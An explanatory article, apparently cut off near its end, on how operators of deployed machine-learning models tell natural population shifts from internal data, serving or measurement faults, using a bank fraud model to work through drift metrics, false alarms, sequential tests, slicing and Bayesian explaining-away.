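# Telling natural change from internal faults when a deployed model shifts

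## What can make a deployed model's numbers shift?

A deployed model is a machine-learning model in regular use. It takes in new data and returns predictions that people or other software act on. Examples include the models banks use to spot card fraud, the models online shops use to rank products, and the large language models behind chat assistants. A model's operators track a few numbers over time that describe its inputs, how often it gives each kind of answer and, where they can find out, how often it is wrong. A *shift* is a difference in these numbers between an earlier period that operators take as normal, the *reference window*, and the current period, the *evaluation window*.

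A deployed model's numbers shift routinely. Some shifts come from changes in the world, such as a season, a holiday or a new mix of users, and need no repair. But a broken data feed or a bad software update can push the same numbers in the same direction. Operators often attribute shifts to outside changes, which delays the repair when the cause is a fault.

An imaginary bank uses a model to score every card payment for fraud, and flags each payment whose score exceeds a threshold. It flagged 1.00% of payments in October and 1.31% in November, a relative rise of 31%. November also brought Black Friday and the start of the Christmas shopping season, which might explain the rise. To judge whether they do, the bank needs to know what else could have caused it.

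### From a purchase to a number on a dashboard

A payment goes through several steps before it counts towards that percentage. Suppose a customer buys a pair of shoes for €60. The shop's terminal records the purchase as a row of data with the amount, time, merchant and country. The bank's data pipeline, the set of programs that carry data to the model, uses that row and earlier ones to compute the model's inputs, such as the ratio of this amount to the customer's usual spending. The model turns the inputs into a score. The serving software, which runs the model and returns its answers, sends out a flag or no flag. Another program counts flags and payments and puts the result on a dashboard. If the customer disputes the payment, an outcome may arrive weeks later.

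Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe a similar chain based on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, three of the groups at banks. They found that numbers from the end of the chain are affected by problems at every earlier link, including bad data, a degraded model, a changed environment and a mistaken decision rule. The flagged share is one of these numbers. One team expected its model to give a positive answer in about 5% of cases, and took a jump to 20% as a sign that "something is wrong with our population or something is wrong with the model".

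A component belongs to the system even if another company runs it. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), one participant blamed poor answers from generative AI mainly on dependence on outside providers' language models. If a provider updates its model, the change is internal to every product that relies on it, even if the product's operators know little about it.

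### Two ways the world can change

Statisticians write X for a model's inputs and Y for the true outcome, which for the bank is fraud or no fraud. P(X) describes how common each kind of payment is. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", describes how often payments with the same inputs turn out to be fraud.

A change in P(X) can account for the bank's whole rise. Suppose the model flags 4.6% of large online purchases and 0.6% of all other payments. If large online purchases make up 10% of payments in October, the model flags 1.00% of the total. If they make up 17.75% in November, the same model with the same threshold and no fault flags 1.31%.

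A change in P(Y|X) on its own cannot explain the 31%, because an unchanged model computes its score from X alone. As long as the mix of payments stays the same, the mix of scores does too, however much of the activity is fraud. Suppose thieves start buying low-value gift cards, which used to be almost always honest purchases. Those purchases are now riskier, and the change can do a great deal of damage, but the flagged share may hardly move.

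*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2022) illustrates both kinds of shift with a model that predicts whether a New York taxi rider will tip more than 20%. On New Year's Eve, more rides cluster around Times Square, which changes P(X), but riders tip the same as before for a given kind of ride. In a recession, riders tip less for the same rides, which changes P(Y|X).

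Covariate shift, or virtual drift, usually means a change in P(X), and concept drift, or real drift, usually means a change in P(Y|X). The terms are easy to confuse. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines them this way, but then gives holiday spending as an example of real drift and new fraud tactics as an example of virtual drift, which looks like the reverse of its definitions. A holiday can cause both, though. Gift shopping makes large purchases more common, and it probably also makes any given large purchase more likely to be legitimate.

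### Four explanations for one rise

The bank's rise might have no particular cause. Any metric fluctuates even when nothing relevant has changed, and this *ordinary variation* is larger where the counts are small. A practitioner in the focus groups could easily see metrics move but found the changes hard to interpret: "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down."

If the holiday explanation is right, the cause is a *population change*, a change in the people, events or requests the model handles that arises outside the system. Christmas shopping could cause one, as could a new student account that brings in younger customers or a fraud ring that has just moved into the country.

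An *internal change* is any change inside the system, intended or not. The bank's fraud team may have lowered the threshold on 1 November to catch more fraud in the busy weeks. Flags then rise as the team planned, even if customers behave exactly as they did in October. Intended changes can also go wrong. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues about changes to decision rules that are technically valid, so the system runs normally, but still lead to the wrong action.

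An *internal fault* is a change or defect inside the system that makes it work worse than intended. A *data fault* lies in how the system records facts or turns them into inputs. One team in the focus groups took a few months to notice that a filter had thrown out a quarter of its data. Shankar and Parameswaran distinguish stale data, where a broken job leaves the model with old values, from corrupted data, such as when a new map service sends kilometres to a model that uses miles. A *serving fault* lies in the software or hardware that runs the model, such as a server that still runs last year's version.

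Finally, the measurement may be wrong even though the model and its inputs haven't changed. If the dashboard program loses about 24% of the unflagged payments before it divides flags by payments, it reports a true flag rate of 1.00% as 1.31%. Customers notice nothing, because no decision has changed. Errors in recording outcomes can distort a measured error rate in the same way. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such errors from faults in the inputs because they affect only how engineers measure performance. If somebody retrains the model on the faulty records, however, the errors affect the model too.

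Several of these explanations can be true in the same month.

### Cents for euros

A small data fault can shift a model's numbers in the same way a holiday would. *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems* (Baier and Dragiev, 2021), which draws on almost ten years of running such systems, gives the example of a software update after which money values arrive in cents instead of euros. If every payment changed at once, amounts would rise a hundredfold and somebody would notice within the hour.

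Suppose instead that only one new version of the bank's phone app sends amounts in cents, and that 0.31% of payments come through it. The €60 pair of shoes reaches the model as 6,000. If the model flags all such payments, the flagged share rises from 1.00% to 1.31%. If the average payment was €60 before, the recorded average rises to about €78. No program crashes or displays an error message, and the November dashboard shows higher spending and more flags.

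The monitor that Baier and Dragiev propose probably would not distinguish natural change from an internal fault. At regular intervals it compares each input's recent values with those in the training data, and it raises an alarm when the distance between the two exceeds a threshold. An alarm on payment amounts means only that they differ from those in training. Inflation, the paper's example of a natural cause, would set off the same alarm as an internal fault. The paper adds that natural shifts typically appear gradually, which helps identify inflation but is much less useful for Black Friday, which starts overnight.

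### Origin and effect

People who call a shift natural often mean both that it came from outside and that it does no harm. Either, both or neither of these claims could be true of the bank's rise.

| | Harmless to the model's performance | Harmful to the model's performance |
|---|---|---|
| **External origin** | Holiday shoppers make more large online purchases. The bank flags more payments, and the same proportion of flags turn out to be fraud. | Honest gift buyers now look like thieves to the model. Most of the extra flags hit honest customers. |
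| **Internal origin** | The fraud team lowers the threshold on purpose, and the extra flags catch the extra fraud it was after. | A software update sends some amounts in cents, and the bank flags small, honest purchases. |

Only the top left cell is a *benign shift*, meaning one that comes from population change and does no material harm to the model's performance. Evidence that the cause is external rules out the bottom row but not the top right cell, where population change does material harm.

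Practitioners' experience fits the table. Leest and colleagues write that a team can't tell from a change's source or size whether to step in, since both internal errors and external changes range from trivial to critical. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, describes a case where page visits by younger users suddenly drop in the data behind a model that predicts which customers will leave. Two of the possible causes are external. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineers can wait, or a competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. The third possible cause is internal. A change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case somebody has to repair the pipeline.

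### How often is the cause internal?

Some practitioners think that internal errors cause most apparent drift. If they are right, the bank should doubt the holiday explanation from the start. The chief technology officer of one monitoring company has estimated that human errors cause 80% of the drifts its service captures. This is one executive's estimate, with no count to support it, and the company makes money by finding such errors.

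In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined 96 outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. They found that 60 had little to do with machine learning itself, and many of those came from coordinating work across many computers. Outage counts cannot give the share of shifts that come from faults, because they cover only known failures and leave out months when the numbers rose because of a holiday and nothing broke.

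The focus groups have the same weakness, because the researchers asked people to walk through incidents and did not check the accounts against tickets or dashboards. Missing, stale or wrong data was the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study with 18 engineers, ranks "unnatural" drift, such as missing or corrupted data, as a more frequent problem than natural drift, partly because frequent retraining had dealt with natural drift before it became a problem. Several engineers also counted Covid as unnatural drift, so the term does not mean internal. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, problems with model performance made up 38% of the issues reported, but that category includes both changes in user behaviour and badly formatted data.

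None of these figures gives the share of rises like the bank's that turned out to have an internal cause, which is what the bank needs. They are enough reason to consider a fault possible on the first day, but not enough to estimate its probability.

### Late and missing outcomes

In early December, the bank mostly cannot check whether November's extra flags were fraud, which would be the direct way to settle the question. Fraud may come to light only through a manual investigation, a customer's report or a later chargeback (the reversal of a payment that the customer has disputed). Cardholders commonly have one to three months to dispute a payment, and until that time has run out, the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that the payment was legitimate.

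Shankar and Parameswaran show the effect on a toy timeline with three predictions. Accuracy is unknown for the first two time steps because no outcome has arrived, and measured accuracy is 100% for the next three. The third prediction, made at step five, is wrong, but measured accuracy falls to 67% only at step six, when the outcome arrives.

Some outcomes are never observed. If the bank blocks a flagged payment, no chargeback can follow, and the bank may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. A few teams in the focus groups deal with this by letting the model score a small portion of traffic without acting on the result. Others said regulation or the risk of losses ruled this out.

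So operators rely instead on measures they can see immediately: the distribution of each input, the share of missing values, the spread of scores, and the number of flags. Baier and Dragiev recommend watching the inputs because a payment company may wait weeks to learn whether a customer has paid. But these indirect signs raise many false alarms, and Leest and colleagues describe their correlation with actual losses in performance as weak. They also don't establish the cause. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that a statistical test can detect a changed distribution and still give little help in deciding whether a parsing error or a seasonal change caused it.

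It can be easy to explain a drop in performance with a plausible story. One engineer in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, who always got outcomes at least two weeks late, saw little use in tracking data metrics except as cover. If somebody asked why performance had dropped, the engineer could find "a slight shift in the user behavior" in the data.

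## Is the shift larger than ordinary variation?

Before the bank looks for a cause of its 31% rise, it should check whether chance alone could have produced it.

Whether the rise is larger than ordinary variation depends on the number of payments. A bank with 2,000 payments a month would have flagged 20 in October and 26 in November. If payments are independent, the difference between two such months has a standard error (roughly, its typical size when nothing has changed) of 0.34 percentage points, slightly more than the rise itself. A bank with a million payments a month would have flagged 10,000 in October and 13,100 in November. Its standard error is only 0.015 points, and the rise is about 20 times as large.

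The large bank can rule out sampling noise, but not all ordinary variation. Its flagged share may rise and fall every month for many small reasons, so the bank should also check how much the share moved between earlier months in which nothing went wrong.

### How a drift alarm works

A model may have dozens of inputs, so operators automate the comparison with monitors like the one Baier and Dragiev propose. These monitors differ in how they measure the gap between the reference window and the evaluation window and how they set the alarm threshold.

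Some alarms use a two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It compares the share of payments below each amount in the two windows and finds the largest difference between the shares. It then uses that difference and the sample sizes to calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if both windows came from the same distribution. If nothing has changed, an alarm that goes off when the p-value is below 1% will still go off on about 1% of checks.

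Other alarms use a distance with a fixed threshold. The most common one in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, examine in detail. Analysts first sort an input's values into groups. If q is a group's share of the reference window and P is its share of the evaluation window, then

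PSI = the sum over all groups of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The table applies the formula to the change in the mix of payments that would explain the bank's whole rise.

| Kind of payment | October share (q) | November share (P) | P − q | ln(P / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
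| Large online purchases | 0.1000 | 0.1775 | 0.0775 | 0.574 | 0.044 |
| All other payments | 0.9000 | 0.8225 | −0.0775 | −0.090 | 0.007 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.051 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one. The bank's PSI of 0.051 therefore triggers no alert, even though the change is enough to increase its flags by 31%.

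The rule of thumb also doesn't account for sample size. With k groups, n current records and a much larger reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (k − 1)/n. For ten groups, that is 0.18 with 50 records and 0.0009 with 10,000. A PSI of 0.15 is therefore unremarkable with 50 records but overwhelming evidence of a change with 10,000. If a group is empty in one of the windows, the PSI is infinite.

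Two-sample tests do take sample size into account, but with large samples they can flag shifts too small to matter. A small p-value is evidence that a shift is real, not that it is big. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men in samples of 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, low enough to raise an alarm, though most practitioners would ignore the change.

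### How false alarms add up

Suppose the bank's model has 22 independent inputs, and the bank tests each one daily at a 1% false-alarm rate. On a day when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^22, or about 20%. A 30-day month of 660 tests produces 6.6 false alarms on average, and a month would have none only about once in 60 years. If the inputs are correlated, the average is still 6.6, but the alarms cluster on fewer days.

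The bank should therefore expect a few alarms in November whatever happens. It could probably attribute most of them to Christmas shopping, whichever inputs they came from.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Testing each of the 22 inputs at 1%/22, or about 0.045%, lowers the chance of a false alarm on any given day to about 1%. However, a real shift then has to be larger to trigger an alarm.

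In the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted drift detectors' false alarms in a simulation. The fixed reference was Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 inputs and about 30,000 usable records. Singh drew 30 daily batches at random from the same data, so every alarm was false. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each run with five random seeds. In a separate experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years over ten days to measure how often each detector flagged the change.

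| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Share of days with an alarm during a 20-year age shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Classifier trained to tell new records from old | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

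PSI's alarms at the smallest batch size are expected, because with ten groups and 50 records, chance alone gives an average PSI of 0.18, just under the threshold of 0.2. With 14 inputs, at least one will almost always cross it. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs at once, raised hardly any false alarms but missed the age shift completely.

The KS counts are less plausible. Fourteen independent tests at the stated 5% level should raise an alarm on about 15 days out of 30, but Singh reports less than one. The paper's tables also show the same counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, although its abstract says the correction reduces false alarms. The simulation is good evidence that PSI is unreliable on small batches, but it only weakly supports the claim that the KS test rarely raises false alarms in practice.

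Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, and only nine report one in live production. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) quotes an engineer who described "alert fatigue" as a pain point of being on call. People who get several false alarms a week may start to dismiss every alarm, including one caused by a broken data feed.

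### Why thirty days are not thirty observations

Singh drew each day's batch independently, but a real bank's transactions on one day resemble those of the day before. A sale runs for a week, a customer on holiday pays in a foreign currency for the whole trip, and a fraud ring continues until someone stops it, so five high days in a row may have a single cause.

The lag-one autocorrelation r is the correlation between each day's value and the next day's. For estimating an average, n days with this correlation carry about as much information as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent days. If r is 0.6, 30 days are equivalent to about 30 × 0.4/1.6 = 7.5 independent ones. The manual page for *equiv_sample_size*, a function in the data-analysis language NCL, recommends the formula only for series of 50 values or more. For 30 days, the exact calculation under the same assumptions gives about 8, so the approximation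 error is small here.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent values, so a bank that treats 30 daily values as independent when they are equivalent to only 7.5 independent ones will think its monthly average is twice as precise as it is. An alarm that should go off by chance 5% of the time will then do so about a third of the time.

Operators can estimate the larger variance directly, or fit a model that predicts each day from the days before and test only its prediction errors. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) recommends the second approach where autocorrelation is strong.

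Using the same reference window every day also makes the daily tests dependent on one another. If the window is October and October was unusually quiet, every day in November looks busy by comparison. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) presents a test that accounts for this dependence.

### Tests that stay valid under daily checking

Repeated checking is a known problem in clinical trials, where researchers are tempted to look at results as they come in. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that ten unadjusted looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20% (James Lind Library, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). A stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings the overall rate back to 5%. That works for a trial with ten planned looks, but a deployed model has no planned end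 date. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated indefinitely.

*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The bank starts with an imaginary €1 and bets every day against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. Statisticians call the payoff on each euro staked an *e-value*, which averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The bank's current fortune is the product of all the e-values so far.

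A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the chance of getting rich in a fair game. If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and the chance that the fortune *ever* reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. The bank can therefore check every day for years, raise an alarm only at €20, and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If something has changed, well-chosen bets win on average and the fortune grows.

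Farran built such a test for a model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted probabilities match what happens, and compared it with seven standard detectors on 10,000 simulated data streams. Farran's test raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams, while four of the seven detectors, at their default settings, raised one in about 90% or more. Another detector, ADWIN, raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams and detected an abrupt change with a delay of 27 observations, compared with 77 for Farran's test, but its false alarm rate isn't guaranteed over an unlimited period. Farran's guarantee assumes that observations are independent when nothing has changed, so autocorrelation can still cause extra false alarms. The test also needs true outcomes, which reach the bank weeks late.

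Anytime-valid tests can also exclude some variation that doesn't indicate a fault. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict which American mortgage borrowers will repay early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance and early repayments jump. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments as given and uses only *which* loans borrowers repaid early, so a refinancing wave alone does not trigger it.

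Xu also measured how much AUC, a common performance score, varies while the relationship between the model's scores and early repayment stays the same. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen loan that was repaid early above a randomly chosen one that was not. For each month from 2004 to 2015, Xu kept the real loans and the real number of early repayments but redrew at random which loans borrowers repaid early, holding that relationship fixed. For a model retrained every year, the redrawn data reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUC (95% interval 57% to 100%). A team that treated every dip in AUC as a sign of a weakening model would mostly be reacting to chance and changes in the mix of loans.

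### Faults too small for the metric

A metric can also stay within its usual range while part of the system is broken. Suppose a chat assistant normally fails on 5% of requests, and after an update it fails on every request from one old phone model, which sends 1% of the traffic. The overall failure rate becomes 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 5%, or 5.95%. If the rate usually varies between 4% and 6%, this increase looks like ordinary variation.

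A result "within normal variation" may therefore mean only that the metric cannot detect the fault. Operators can calculate in advance which faults it would miss. To push this failure rate from 5% to above 6%, a fault that breaks every request it touches must affect more than 1.05% of traffic, while one that only doubles the failure rate of those requests must affect more than 20%.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to testing new software on a small share of traffic, gives a similar example. A faulty version fails on 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so it adds one percentage point to the overall error rate, and the errors are "barely visible" on the overall graph.

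Input monitors have the same weakness. Suppose the app version that sends amounts in cents moves 0.31% of the bank's payments into the group of large online purchases. The PSI is about 0.0001, roughly 1/500 of the holiday mix's PSI, although both changes raise the flags by 31%. A monitor on the average amount, which rises from €60 to €78, would be more likely to catch the fault.

Shifts can also cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two inputs that change together, one raising customers' predicted risk and the other lowering it, so the average barely moves. When several faults affect different users at different times, the total can look like noise. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how this at first made complaints hard to tell from "normal variation".

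### Breaking the numbers down

Operators can undo the dilution by computing the same metric separately for each platform, software version and user group. If 100 of the assistant's 10,000 daily requests come from the old phone, and about five of those fail on a normal day, the jump to 100 failures after the update is obvious without a statistical test. In Google's example, a graph split by version immediately shows that the new version produces most of the errors.

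A small change in overall accuracy can also hide a large drop for one group of users. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference could come from a large drop for one group of patients.

A breakdown can also provide evidence about the cause. Christmas shoppers use both old and new versions of the bank's app, so a holiday should raise the flagged share in both. If the whole rise comes from payments through one new version, the holiday is a poor explanation, though still a possible one, because customers who update early may shop differently. An even rise across versions doesn't rule out an internal fault, because a faulty shared component, such as a currency-conversion service, could affect them all.

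Splitting requests into slices requires more tests, each on less data. Five platforms, four versions and ten user groups make 19 slices if operators look at each attribute separately, and 200 if they combine all three. Testing 22 inputs in each of 200 slices takes 4,400 tests a day, and a 1% false-alarm rate means 44 false alarms a day. If 10,000 requests divide evenly among the 200 slices, each slice has 50, the batch size at which PSI raised a false alarm every day in Singh's simulation.

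Correcting for so many tests also hides real differences. *meval* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, warns that the correction creates a high chance of missing non-negligible differences. Mild faults are the most likely to be missed. Suppose operators test only the failure rate, in 200 slices, and want a 1% chance of any false alarm per day. The significance threshold for each slice is then 0.005%. In a slice with 100 requests a day and normally 5 failures, a jump to 100 failures would still set off the alarm, but a rise to 10 would not, because 10 or more failures would occur by chance on about 2.8% of days.

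Operators can limit the number of tests by choosing in advance what to watch. Google recommends using perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. In Singh and colleagues' framework for finding harmed subgroups, experts set a minimum group size and a minimum drop in performance before testing. A minimum size of 5% of traffic would keep the number of alarms manageable but leave out the old phones.

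## How far does a natural explanation lower the chance of a fault?

Suppose the bank has checked that its 31% rise is too large for ordinary variation, and that customers shopped more in November. The extra shopping could explain the rise, so a fault is now less likely than it seemed when the rise first appeared. We can use probability theory to calculate how much less likely. In the example below, a fault is still more likely than it was before the rise.

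### Causes that compete

*Explaining away* means that confirming one cause of an effect makes another possible cause less likely. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped popularize the idea, gives an example in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (1988). A boy named Joe can read, which suggests that he is over seven. Learning that his father is a professor of English weakens that suggestion, because the father's job could explain why Joe can read.

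An earlier version of the paper, Pearl (1987), uses the example of a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could have caused. Pearl points out that learning of one cause makes the other less likely, but only once somebody has observed the effect. Before anyone looks at the lawn, learning that the sprinkler was on is no evidence about rain. Likewise, if busy seasons and faults are independent, news of a busy season is no evidence about faults until the bank's alarm goes off, and then it is evidence against a fault.

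Confirming one cause often makes another less likely, but not always. Wellman and Henrion (1993) showed in *Explaining 'explaining away'* that it can also make the other more likely, depending on how the two combine to produce the effect.

### A model of the bank's alarm

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in any month when the flagged share is well above normal. Before looking at the monitor, the bank estimates a 30% chance of a busy season, meaning an actual surge in shopping and not just a date on the calendar, and a 10% chance of a fault. It treats the two as independent. All the numbers are invented.

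The bank also needs to say how the causes combine. The usual choice is a *noisy-OR* model, in which each cause that is present gets its own independent chance to set off the alarm. A busy season succeeds with probability 0.6 and a fault with probability 0.8. Background causes, which stand for everything the bank has not listed, succeed with probability 0.02. The alarm stays silent only if every cause that is present fails to set it off, so

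P(alarm) = 1 − (the product of the failure probabilities of the causes present)

With both a busy season and a fault, the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.98 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.922. The table applies the formula to all four situations and shows how many alarms the bank could expect in 10,000 such months.

| Busy season | Fault | Probability of this situation | Probability of an alarm | Alarms in 10,000 months |
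|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.63 | 0.020 | 126 |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.608 | 1,642 |
| No | Yes | 0.07 | 0.804 | 563 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.03 | 0.922 | 276 |
| All months | | 1.00 | | 2,607 |

Of the 2,607 months with an alarm, 839 have a fault, so an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 32%. If the bank then confirms a busy season, only the second and fourth rows apply. In those rows, 276 of the 1,918 months with an alarm have a fault, so the probability falls to 14%. If the bank rules out a busy season, the probability rises to 82%.

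### Why the probability stays above 10%

The floor is easiest to see with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% chance of a fault is odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. In a busy season, the probability of an alarm is 0.922 with a fault and 0.608 without one. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.922/0.608, or about 1.52, which raises them to 0.168, a 14% chance.

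In a noisy-OR model, a fault never makes an alarm less likely, so the multiplier can't be less than 1 and the probability can't fall below the original 10%. It falls back to 10% only if a busy season is certain to set off the alarm, a condition that Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note for the general case in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*. The alarm is then no evidence of a fault, because the bank would have seen it with or without one.

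The next table varies how strongly a busy season acts on the alarm, which the bank would have to estimate from earlier years.

| Chance that a busy season sets off the alarm | Probability of a fault after the alarm | After the bank confirms a busy season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 24% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 23% | 10% |

Confirming a weak natural cause still leaves considerable reason to suspect a fault. Pearl distinguishes complete from possible explanations using the example of a car that won't start. Missing spark plugs fully explain the failure, so the driver has no further reason to suspect the battery. Old spark plugs might explain it, but the battery could still be dead.

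The floor of 10% applies if the bank knows only that the alarm went off. But the bank also knows the size of the rise, which can be more informative. The tutorial *Patterns of inference* illustrates this with two random whole numbers from 0 to 9 that add up to 9. Anyone who learns the first number can work out the second. Similarly, if the bank knew that Christmas shopping adds 31% to its flags, and flags rose by 31%, shopping would account for the whole rise, so the probability of a fault that adds another 30% could fall below 10%. A fault that barely changes the number of flags would be about as likely as before.

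### Evidence that a fault could have produced

In the example so far, the bank knows for certain that the season was busy. In practice, it would infer this from data that a fault can also affect.

*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel 2013, first published in 1990) describes a man, Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He might have a cold, or a cat might have set off an allergy. He then sees small paw prints on the furniture, which suggest a cat and make a cold less likely. Then a small dog barks in the next room. The dog could have left the paw prints, so the cat becomes less likely and the cold more likely again. With the paper's probabilities, the chance of a cold is 52% after the sneezing, 27% after the paw prints and about 45% after the barking.

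The bank might take a rise in the average payment from €60 to €78 as a sign of Christmas shopping. If an engineer later finds that one version of the app sends amounts in cents, that fault also explains the higher average. The bank then has direct evidence of a fault and less evidence of a busy season. Sales figures from the shops would better confirm a busy season, because they don't pass through the bank's pipeline.

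### When confirming one cause makes another more likely

Wellman and Henrion's condition for explaining away compares the four alarm probabilities. For two independent causes, confirming one lowers the probability of the other if

P(alarm | both) × P(alarm | neither) < P(alarm | season only) × P(alarm | fault only)

For the bank, the left side is 0.922 × 0.02, or 0.018, and the right side is 0.608 × 0.804, or 0.489. A fault makes an alarm about 40 times as likely in a quiet month but only 1.5 times as likely in a busy one. A noisy-OR model always meets the condition, except in limiting cases where the two sides are equal.

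If the causes need each other, the inequality reverses. Henrion and Druzdzel give the example of smoke from a fire that needs both flammable material and a spark. Finding flammable material after seeing smoke makes it more likely that there was a spark.

Some software faults behave like this. Suppose a fault makes a server return wrong values only under heavy load. In a quiet month the fault has no effect, so the probability of an alarm stays at the background level of 0.02. A busy season raises that probability to 0.1 without the fault and to 0.9 with it. With the same priors as before, an alarm raises the probability of the fault from 10% to 42%, and then confirming a busy season raises it to 50%.

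An unobserved third cause can have a similar effect. In *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, Druzdzel and Henrion (2013, originally 1993) construct an example with two known causes and an unobserved third. If the third cause is present, the effect has probability 0.99 with both known causes, 0.8 with either one and 0.6 with neither. If it is absent, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.2 and 0. Whether the third cause is present or absent, confirming one known cause makes the other less likely. But if the third cause has a 50% chance of being present, the averages are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3. Because 0.99 × 0.3 is greater than 0.5 × 0.5, confirming one known cause then makes the other more likely. Druzdzel and Henrion prove that this can't happen in a noisy-OR model, so the bank's result depends on that model being roughly right.

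### When busy seasons bring faults

The calculation also assumed that faults are as common in busy months as in quiet ones. That may be wrong, because heavy traffic strains servers and teams may rush out releases before a holiday. Suppose the probability of a fault is 25% in a busy season. The odds before the alarm are then 0.25/0.75, or 0.333. Multiplying by 1.52 gives odds of about 0.51, or a probability of 34%.

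So a bank that assumed faults were independent of busy seasons would have lowered its estimated chance of a fault from 32% to 14% after confirming a busy season, when the correct figure was 34%. A busy season lowers the chance of a fault by offering another explanation for the alarm, but it also raises that chance because faults are more common in busy periods.

Which effect is larger depends on how common faults are in quiet months. If the probability of a fault in those months is 10%, the probability after an alarm is 46%, and it falls to 34% once a busy season is confirmed. If faults are almost confined to busy seasons, with a probability of 1% in quiet months, the probability after an alarm is 33%. Confirming the season barely changes it, to 34%, so the seasonal explanation should not reassure the bank. Cruz and colleagues describe the extreme case with two kinds of mosquito that rarely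 bite but almost always bite together. If a patient has a disease that both carry, confirming a bite from one kind makes a bite from the other more likely.

### After a passed test

The bank can also test for a fault directly. Suppose its internal test catches 70% of such faults and wrongly fails 5% of sound systems. A pass is more reassuring when the test catches a larger share of faults.

A faulty system passes with probability 0.30 and a sound one with probability 0.95. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.30/0.95, or 0.316. If the causes are independent and the probability of a fault starts at 14%, a pass lowers it to about 5%. A failure would multiply the odds by 0.70/0.05, or 14, and raise the probability from 14% to 70%.

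If faults are more common in busy seasons, passing the same tests only lowers the probability of a fault from 34% to 14%. A team that reports "the season explains it and the tests passed" could therefore have a 5% or a 14% risk of a fault, depending on how often its system breaks in busy periods.

Running the same test again would help little, because it would probably miss the same faults. A second test with the same error rates would lower the chance of a fault from 5% to 1.7%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. The calculation also assumes that a busy season doesn't affect the test. If heavy traffic makes a fault-free system fail the test more often, the bank needs a different false-alarm rate for busy months.

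### When an investigation is worth its cost

Whether 5% is low enough depends on what the bank stands to lose. Suppose a missed fault costs €400,000 and a full investigation costs €10,000. If an investigation would find any fault and prevent the whole loss, it pays for itself when

probability of a fault × €400,000 > €10,000

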